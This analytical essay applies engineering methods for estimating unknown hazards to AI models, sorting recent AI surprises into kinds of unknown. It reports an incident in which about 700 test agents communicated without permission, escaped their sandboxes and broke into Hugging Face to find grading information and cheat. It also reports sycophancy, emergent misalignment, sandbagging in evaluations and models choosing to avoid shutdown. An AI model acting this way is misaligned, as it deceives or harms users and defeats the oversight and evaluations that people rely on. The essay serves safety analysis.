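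- Prevention means avoiding the uncertainty, for example by keeping the design simple or restricting where a car may operate. A shuttle on a fenced track will meet few unfamiliar objects.
- Removal means finding and correcting weaknesses, either through analysis during design or by observing cars in use.
- Tolerance means building a car that can cope with uncertainty. It may have several sensors with overlapping views, or software that can signal its own uncertainty.
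- Forecasting means estimating how much uncertainty remains and how often it will matter, so that the company can decide whether to release the car.

They would start with prevention, since it makes the other measures unnecessary. But they don't think prevention and removal can ever be enough on open roads, so the car also needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios.

They then say that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. This partly conflicts with the previous point and seems too pessimistic. A radar can detect a rental scooter ahead even if its designers had never heard of one, because they only needed to know that solid objects reflect radio waves. Tolerance is weaker when the product responds to something new exactly as its designers intended. For example, a defibrillator designed to suspend treatment near a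 magnet can also do so near a phone that contains one.

Gansch and Adee prefer removing ontological uncertainty during use. This deals with things that did not exist when the product was designed, but a customer may be the first to encounter each surprise. A manufacturer that relies on this approach should therefore restrict early use so that the first surprises do little harm.

### Estimating the chance of something new

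During his codebreaking work in the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to forecast kinds of event that nobody has seen. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a railway company has recorded 2,000 incidents and sorted them by kind, and 30 of the kinds have occurred exactly once. Choose one of the 2,000 incidents at random and imagine that it happened last. It would have been the first of its kind only if no other incident in the log is of that kind. This is true of 30 incidents, so the chance that the last incident was of a new kind is

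30 / 2,000 = 0.015

or 1.5%. If the same process produces all the incidents and their order doesn't matter, the next incident is in almost the same position as the last one. The chance that it will be of a new kind is therefore also about 1.5%. This is the Good-Turing estimate.

The algebra shows how small the difference is. Let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind i, N the number of incidents so far, and f₁ the number of kinds seen once. The next incident is of a new kind if it is of some kind i that is absent from all N earlier ones:

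P(next is new) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

On average, the share of incidents in the log that are the only one of their kind is

f₁ / N ≈ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare kinds.

Unlike the roulette player, the railway company has a basis for choosing how much probability to set aside for "any other result", because it can see from its log how often one-off cases have occurred.

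The estimate doesn't tell the company how many kinds are missing. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound that also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. To see where it comes from, assume that all the rare kinds are equally common and that each appears λ times on average in a log of this length. With f₀ for the number of unseen kinds, the Poisson distribution gives

f₁ ≈ λ f₀ and f₂ ≈ λ f₁ / 2

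Solving the second equation for λ and putting the result into the first gives

f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2 f₂)

If 10 kinds have occurred twice, the formula estimates 30² / 20 = 45 unseen kinds. The true number tends to be higher, because some rare kinds are rarer than others and the rarest are the most likely to be missing from the log. The formula therefore gives a lower bound, though chance can make any one estimate too high or too low. The unseen kinds together have a probability of only about 1.5%, but there could be hundreds of them if each is rare enough.

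The 1.5% is also uncertain. With these counts, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Analysts can use the same count to judge whether wider consultation is worth the effort. Suppose the first 10 interviews produce 100 mentions of hazards, and 20 hazards have been mentioned only once. The next mention then has about a 20% chance of being new. If 20 interviews produce 200 mentions, and 12 hazards have been mentioned only once, the chance has fallen to about 6%.

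### When the count misleads

The estimate describes only the process that produced the log. If the railway introduces driverless trains next month, the estimate from the log will still be 1.5%, even though the new trains may cause kinds of incident that could not happen before. The estimate therefore can't cover the fifth class of unknown. The company has to start a new count after the change, and its first estimates will be very imprecise.

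The estimate is also unreliable when observations depend on one another. If a clerk files every incident twice, no kind appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero. Similarly, if a storm floods 50 signal boxes in one night for the first time, flooding looks common in the log, although the company has in effect seen it once. In interviews, people who trained together tend to name the same hazards, so the analysts may stop too early.

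The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents. If it sorts them by weather, driver's age and exact time, every incident is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100%, whereas a single category called "accident" gives an estimate of 0%. As with the Deepwater Horizon accident, a useful description has enough detail for someone to act on it.

For a safety analyst, the most serious weakness is that the method counts incidents and ignores harm. Suppose an incident of a familiar kind costs £10,000 on average and one of a new kind costs £10 million. The expected loss from the next incident is then

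familiar kinds: 0.985 × £10,000 ≈ £10,000

new kinds: 0.015 × £10 million = £150,000

New kinds of incident account for 1.5% of incidents but 94% of the expected loss, and nobody can know how much loss an unseen kind will cause. A disaster that makes up one in 100,000 incidents has a 98% chance of being absent from a log of 2,000, and its absence hardly affects the estimate. The 1.5% figure can help the company decide whether to keep looking for new kinds, but it doesn't measure safety.

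### Making room for a new hazard

When someone identifies a new hazard, analysts have to give it a probability, but the old probabilities already add up to 1. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it only moves probability among possibilities already considered. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation, called "reverse Bayesianism".

When evidence rules out a possibility, ordinary Bayesian reasoning shares its probability among the others and leaves their ratios unchanged. Reverse Bayesianism runs the other way. A new possibility takes probability from the old ones, again without changing their ratios. If the new hazard gets probability q, each old probability p becomes

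p′ = (1 − q) p

Suppose a railway analyst assigns probabilities to the possible causes of the next major stoppage: 0.5 to damaged track, 0.3 to a power cut and 0.2 to driver error. A colleague then suggests radio interference with the cab equipment, which she had never considered, and she gives it 0.1. The third column of the table shows her new probabilities under the rule, with damaged track still 2.5 times as likely as driver error.

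| Cause of the next stoppage | Before | Reverse Bayesianism | If interference explains half the "driver errors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged track | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Power cut | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Driver error | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Radio interference | Not considered | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The rule doesn't tell her to choose 0.1. She has to get that number from somewhere else.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to one another. In the last column, the analyst remembers several stoppages in which drivers insisted that their displays had been wrong. The company blamed the drivers, but interference would explain these cases better. She should then take the whole 0.1 from driver error and leave the probabilities for the track and the power supply unchanged.

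Becoming aware of interference changed what the analyst could infer from the old records, even though no new evidence had arrived. This weakens the defence that she took two steps, first becoming aware of interference and then reconsidering the evidence, and that the rule covers only the first. The rule is therefore a sensible default when a new hazard is unrelated to the evidence behind the old figures, and an analyst should check this before using it.

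### Forecasting rare cases of a named behaviour

Sometimes analysts have identified a harmful event but run too few tests to observe it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in language models, AI systems that generate text. A developer may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. Most of the researchers worked for the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested.

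Researchers first choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For each test query, they then measure the probability that the model's answer will show that behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a probability of one in a million, so they can learn from it without seeing a harmful answer. Finally, they look at how the highest probability rises as they try more queries.

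The method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, after a transformation. Put simply, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. The figures in this example are invented:

| Number of queries | Highest probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ ≈ 0.002 | Forecast |
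| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ ≈ 0.017 | Forecast |

The worst of 1,000 test queries succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about once in 60 tries.

In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted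 a curve to all the test queries.

For most of these forecasts, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the same information expressed in different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers and looked for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

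Jones and colleagues also tested whether the instructions a business gives a model, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant, could make it choose harmful actions, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the model only answered multiple-choice questions, and they warn that it might behave differently in other settings.

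Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a chance of 1 in 50,000 of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.86

even though no single query looks dangerous.

The results are encouraging for a developer who knows what to look for and expects future queries to resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model and people may find new uses for it. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries they have in mind.

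The method also needs a test for whether an answer shows the behaviour, so somebody has to name the behaviour first. It reduces uncertainty about how often a named behaviour will occur, but it can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody has defined. To look for such harms, people could read a sample of answers, sort the problems by kind and count the kinds that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate would then give the chance that the next problem is of a new kind, but it wouldn't identify that kind.

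## Surprises from AI models sorted by kind of unknown

Jones and colleagues can forecast how often a language model will misbehave only after someone has named the behaviour. In some of the surprises that AI researchers and companies reported in 2025 and 2026, nobody had named it. In others somebody had, but the people making the decision didn't hear about it or weren't persuaded. Sorting such cases into the five classes requires knowing what people expected beforehand, which few of them wrote down.

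### Can a chatbot help a beginner in the laboratory?

By 2025, language models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, and researchers worried that the models might help beginners make dangerous viruses. Nobody knew whether the models' knowledge would help beginners do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tried to find out.

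The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. One group could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

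Expectations are unusually well documented here because the researchers had to assume success rates to decide how many people to recruit. A companion study also asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, what they expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
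| Experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |

If the forecast of 27% had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed. But the trial does not refute their view that AI models would roughly double the success rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

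The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a post hoc analysis and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

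This is a known gap because the researchers could state the question before they started, and the trial narrowed the range of possible answers. The strongest argument for classifying it differently is that the important models did not exist yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They had also simplified some tasks, and nobody had to buy materials or set up a laboratory. These are good reasons to repeat the trial, but the question is still a known gap because anyone can ask it again about each new model.

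The difficulty of the work was a different kind of unknown, because the researchers had considered the question and got the answer wrong, much as the Comet's designers had. Experts and pilot tests had both suggested that beginners would find the work easier than they did.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

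OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company expected the update to go well. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy.

The trial with users could not have filled that gap, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. A good result was at least as likely from a sycophantic model as from an honest one, so by Bayes' rule it gave no reason to lower the probability of sycophancy. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

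This case best fits "facts known to others". Researchers at OpenAI were already studying how models mirror users and how people come to rely on them emotionally, but this work was not part of the release process. Some expert testers had also noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

There is a strong argument that OpenAI instead dismissed the hazard. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the release. They considered holding the update back, then went ahead because users liked it. The argument applies well to the testers' warning, but the testers were mostly worried about tone and style and had not named sycophancy, so the decision-makers overruled a vague unease. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless, which makes it hard to judge how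 much weight the warning deserved.

The update also resembles a perfect storm. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. A test for sycophancy would have detected the problem whichever changes caused it, and OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process.

### Insecure code and praise for Nazis

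Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers already knew it could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a much broader effect, which they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or stated that AI should enslave humans. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis.

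Two comparisons suggested that the undisclosed flaw caused the misbehaviour. Evans explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the misbehaviour went away when the code in the examples was secure, and mostly went away when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only about 6% of the time on 48 questions that it chose in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report both rates in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suspect that the selection inflated the higher one.

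The team found the effect by accident. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Betley explaining that the team had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe what it has learned to do. When the team asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

### Had anyone predicted it?

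Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to rate how surprising each item on a long list of possible findings would be. The list included the real findings, which the researchers rated highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls it a little survey, and says he knows of no earlier theory that predicted this kind of generalisation.

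The survey is better evidence than the recollections of people who said after publication that the result was obvious. But it measured how improbable the result seemed to people who had just read a description of it, so it can't show that nobody had thought of it before. The accidental discovery is stronger evidence that researchers had not conceived of the effect, at least within Betley's team.

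Other people had come fairly close to predicting the result. Mowshowitz mentions one commentator who had expected that changing some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb others. The writer Gwern Branwen asked whether the result was finally hard evidence for the "Waluigi effect", an informal idea from 2023 that training a chatbot to be good also makes an opposite character easier to bring out. Neither idea was specific enough for a company to predict that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis.

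### What the replications changed

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again. They then trained 12 openly available models from four families, each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. They counted emergent misalignment only where the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one, because any fine-tuning can do some damage. Two of the 12 models, both very large, met this test in both runs, and three more met it in one.

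They also found that, in a typical affected run, the model had learned most of the coding task well before its answers to other questions got worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They therefore describe emergent misalignment as an avoidable artefact of too much training.

This helps developers who know about the effect, but they have to test for misbehaviour on unrelated questions to choose the stopping point. Before February 2025, a company teaching a model to write code had little reason to run such tests. In ISO 21448's terms, the effect has moved from unknown hazardous scenarios to known ones.

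The effect is also more common than two models out of 12 suggests. Evans says other narrow datasets produce it in weaker models that insecure code hardly affects. He describes a study by Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during fairly realistic training and then tried to sabotage safety research. Anthropic also trained internal models to answer every request, and these turned out to have some malicious tendencies that nobody intended.

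*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on data with no malicious content, which casts doubt on the original explanation. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in another group's study of misaligned code. Under Schreiber and Goldstein's stricter definition, these cases would count only if they were worse than a suitable harmless control. If they hold up, the cause may be any training that is out of character for a helpful assistant, malicious or not.

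Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces the effect to a feature in the model corresponding to a "misaligned persona". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work arguing that a broadly misaligned character is a more stable solution for the training process than one that misbehaves only when writing code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the question as open because each account is based on different models and data.

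Emergent misalignment fits the class of existing facts known to nobody, because GPT-4o could already generalise in this way before an experiment revealed it. To class it as "dismissed", we would need evidence that people had considered the effect and ruled it out before Betley's team showed it to them, and nothing shows that they had. The best support for that class is the survey, in which informed people found the result hard to believe. An existing coarse entry, such as "fine-tuning may damage safety training", nominally covered the effect, but it would not have led anyone to test a coding model with questions on unrelated topics, such as its choice of dinner guests.

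### About 700 agents and one break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, meaning they carried out long series of actions without a person approving each step. OpenAI had tested the separate, sealed-off environments where it placed the agents, and it expected them to stay there.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had made contact through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Most were apparently looking for information about how their tasks were automatically scored, so that they could cheat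 to pass.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes what she expected when she joined the investigation. She knew that several models were involved, but assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and that reports of "notes" between agents were garbled or described occasional accidents. She also thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. Her account is valuable because she admits specific mistakes, although she wrote it after learning the truth.

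METR's investigation had limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any removals important to the conclusions were noted.

### Perfect storm, dismissed warning or unknown unknown?

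One reason to call the Hugging Face incident a perfect storm is that parts of it were already familiar. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to it: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. Researchers had seen models cheat for a score for at least a decade. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it was not running its usual monitoring of their written reasoning on these tests.

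The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and small chances add up over many agents just as they do over many queries. Even if each agent was very unlikely to find a way to leave messages for the others, at least one might well do so, and then the others only had to notice the messages. An analyst who treated the agents as independent would have put the chance of hundreds working together at practically zero, making the same mistake as someone who multiplies the failure probabilities of two pumps with a shared flaw.

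For Paté-Cornell, however, an event is a perfect storm only if people have already observed how its parts depend on one another. Cotra's surprise suggests that even specialists had rarely seen agents risk failing their own tasks to help a group.

During the escape, the agents used software flaws that nobody had previously discovered. But any security engineer knows that a sealed environment may have an undiscovered flaw, so "unknown unknown" describes the individual flaws better than the escape.

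The dates in OpenAI's separate technical report are the strongest evidence against calling the whole incident an unknown unknown. According to the report, an agent left a message for others on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to link suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. The service broke down on 4 July. Staff repaired it and closed the flaws they had found, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July.

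The agents' communication was an unknown known for those leaders, as the dispute over the O-rings was for the senior officials who launched Challenger. "Dismissed" fits the advice of 27 June, since the staff had seen part of the problem and decided that it could continue. OpenAI does not report that the staff considered a break-in at another company and judged it negligible, so they seem to have dismissed the warning without considering the eventual harm.

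Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's two documents, published on the same day, differ slightly. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". The team that saw forbidden internet access in May could tell at the time that a control had failed, though hindsight makes the stronger wording tempting. A rule that such a failure stops the test until a named person approves a restart would have worked without anyone foreseeing the attack. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules of this kind.

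### Personal advice and a new kind of agent

Hazards that do not exist at the time of assessment are harder to document. The best candidate is a change in how people used ChatGPT. After withdrawing the sycophantic update, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. It had launched GPT-4o almost exactly a year before, in May 2024. Flattery could do more damage in personal advice than in feedback on a poem, for example if a user plans to stop taking medicine.

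OpenAI's phrase "as much" weakens the example because it implies that some people were already using ChatGPT in this way. Even in the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Someone assessing GPT-4o in 2024 could therefore have listed personal advice as a use, and a psychologist might have suggested it. But the assessor could not have measured how common the use would later become and so, as with the phone and the defibrillator, could have listed it correctly while greatly underestimating its frequency.

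The Hugging Face incident also partly fits this class. OpenAI says it designed the controls on its test environments around its understanding of the threat at the time. The main model behind the break-in came from later training, during which agents had already found ways to exchange messages. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of other training in which it deliberately lets agents work together. The agents then developed their own conventions for requests and shared work within a few days. No earlier test of the environment could have included that group of agents or its habits. But the incident is not a clear example of a hazard that only customers could have revealed, because all of this happened inside the company before any release, and OpenAI could have studied it after May.

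### The cases side by side

| Case | What people expected | What happened | Best fit | Best case for another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help for beginners in biology | Experts and superforecasters: 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without | 5.2% and 6.6% succeeded | Known gap | Not yet existing: later models may help more |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI: good test results and satisfied users | Sycophantic answers; withdrawal began within days | Known to others | Dismissed: OpenAI overruled its testers |
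| Emergent misalignment | Surveyed researchers: found such results highly surprising | Training on insecure code led to broad misbehaviour | Existing fact known to nobody | Dismissed: the survey shows disbelief |
| Hugging Face incident | OpenAI: agents would stay isolated | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined a break-in | Known to others, for the leaders in July | Dismissed on 27 June; software flaws unknown to everyone |
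| Personal advice from ChatGPT | OpenAI: not a primary focus | Many more people asked for it | Not yet existing, at that scale | Known to others: people had confided in chatbots for decades |

This table does not show how common each class of surprise is. People wrote about these cases because they were surprising, and the cases were chosen to include an example of each class, so the table would look balanced even if nearly all surprises were of one kind. Reports seldom cover problems that developers caught in time, and they cannot cover problems that nobody has noticed. The selection probably also favours cases where someone inside a company already knew about the problem, because messages and alerts leave a dated record, whereas Betley's team might never have found its result if it had not asked one extra question. To estimate how common each class is, a developer would need a log like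 the railway company's, listing every problem it found, including the dull ones, with a note made beforehand of what its staff expected.

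## Which kinds of unknown are most likely in general-purpose AI

Without a log like the railway company's, nobody can count the unknowns in general-purpose AI models. But the way companies build and sell these models gives some reason to expect more unknowns of certain kinds than in a car or a pump.

### Nobody can write a complete specification

The engineers of an emergency braking system can say what it is for. Rueß and Burton write its safety condition in one line. If S is the set of situations known to be safe, braking must never take the car out of that set:

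EB(S) ⊆ S

Nobody can write down S for a general-purpose model, because whether an answer is safe depends on who is asking and why. OpenAI's closest equivalent to S is its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization and care. OpenAI wants its models to understand what people intend as well as what they literally ask for, but says that current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

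Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for a mismatch between a system's intended function and its specified one. One cause they give is that people let the system make decisions that require intuition or ethical judgement. They were writing about physical systems such as cars, but this cause also applies to chatbots.

These gaps enlarge two of the five classes of unknown. Users already know of uses that the developer has never considered, which belong to the class of facts known to others. They will also invent new uses, which belong to the class of things that do not yet exist.

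Like a general-purpose model, a kitchen knife has no complete specification, but it can hurt people in only a few ways. A model that gives advice can contribute to almost anything a person might be persuaded to do. Its developer can forbid certain results, such as instructions for a nerve agent, without listing every legitimate use, but this works only for harms somebody has already identified.

### Companies measure abilities after training

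OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) describes tests from the previous few days on Astra, a then-unreleased model. The advances were so large that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

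Astra's ability was a known gap, although it could look like an existing fact known to nobody because it was in the model before anyone had measured it. OpenAI had defined the threshold in April 2025, almost 16 months earlier, and was testing for it. This is a good objection to the idea that models' abilities are mostly unforeseeable, but it doesn't cover accidental discoveries such as emergent misalignment.

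Tests can also miss an ability that people are looking for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may bring out more. Suppose that each method testers try has a 10% chance of revealing an ability. If they try 20 independent methods, the chance that they miss it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Thousands of users trying their own methods would almost certainly find it.

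### Researchers understand only part of the inner workings

Researchers still disagree about why training on insecure code makes a model praise Nazis, even though they can reproduce the effect. If they could read a model's tendencies directly from its internal structure, they could look for such effects without first knowing what question to ask. Because they can't, more facts about models remain unknown to everyone.

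However, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Trials had shown what the drug did, and an AI developer could likewise rely on tests of what a model does.

The comparison holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the term "sandbagging" for a model's ability and tendency to perform very differently in evaluations than under real conditions. Even the lowest tier for loss of control in the newer governance framework includes models that can recognise an evaluation when prompted and may underperform if instructed to. Sandbagging might, for example, cut a test's chance of detecting a dangerous ability from 80% to 30%. By the formula used earlier for Rumsfeld's missing evidence, a clean result would then lower the probability that the model has the ability from 0.5 to only 0.41, rather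 than to 0.17.

### Customers build products that the developer does not see

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The company's safety case for its robots would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but Barrett and colleagues say that developers of the most advanced models don't currently supply one.

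Each side then knows only part of the risk, as the railway and the haulage firm did at Hixon. The developer knows how its model tends to fail, and the robot company knows what a software error could do to someone standing nearby. This split adds to the unknowns that are known to others. General-purpose AI also adds to the hazards that do not yet exist, because customers have yet to invent many of the products that will use it.

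A developer can log every request to a model that runs on its own servers, and can therefore argue that it sees far more than Echelon ever saw of its chips. But the log would contain the code the model wrote and no record of what the robot did with it, and a developer that lets customers download the model may have no log at all. Companies could reduce this class of unknowns by sharing information, though most have a commercial reason not to.

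### Companies update the models often

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can develop and release better models more often than ever, so it needs quick tests it can repeat for each release, along with occasional deeper investigations.

Suppose that each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious hazard that the tests miss. Over three years, the chance of at least one such hazard is

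yearly updates: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

monthly updates: 1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.52

A defender of frequent updates would object to giving each update the same 2% risk. If a monthly update changes a twelfth as much and carries a twelfth of the risk, the total is again about 6%. Small changes also make a fault easier to trace, and a company that updates often can correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. This argument is persuasive for small adjustments, but less so when a new version has abilities the last one lacked.

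Updates to a model mainly add unknowns about things that do not exist yet, since the next version is one of them. They also undermine earlier reasons for dismissing a hazard. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of the models' limitations. That reason applied only to models with those limitations, and by August 2026 it no longer held for cyber-attacks.

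### The European duty to look for other risks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, which stem from the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in 2025, sets out a way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume companies that follow it comply with the Act.

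Every signatory has to assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must take into account incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring models after release. Suggested sources include expert panels and interviews with members of the public.

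The code makes a serious attempt to deal with unlisted hazards, but it could still miss some. It counts a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so it may exclude a hazard that weaker models share. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but as part of analysing risks that the company has already identified. A company that follows the steps in order would therefore finish its list before starting this testing. These gaps are less serious because companies have to keep assessing their models and use new information in later lists.

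Companies can also do less for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different scenario and know of no difference that could materially increase the risk. A new version with a fault that nobody has identified could meet all these conditions.

### OpenAI's categories and Anthropic's reports

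OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets such legal requirements. The framework lists the four categories of systemic risk that the EU code specifies, and the duty to look for others has not led to a fifth in this document. Its definition of systemic risk covers "foreseeable and material" risks, which excludes hazards that nobody knows about.

OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Someone must be able to describe a causal path from the capability to harm, and to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions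 of dollars in damage. The harm must not have been possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

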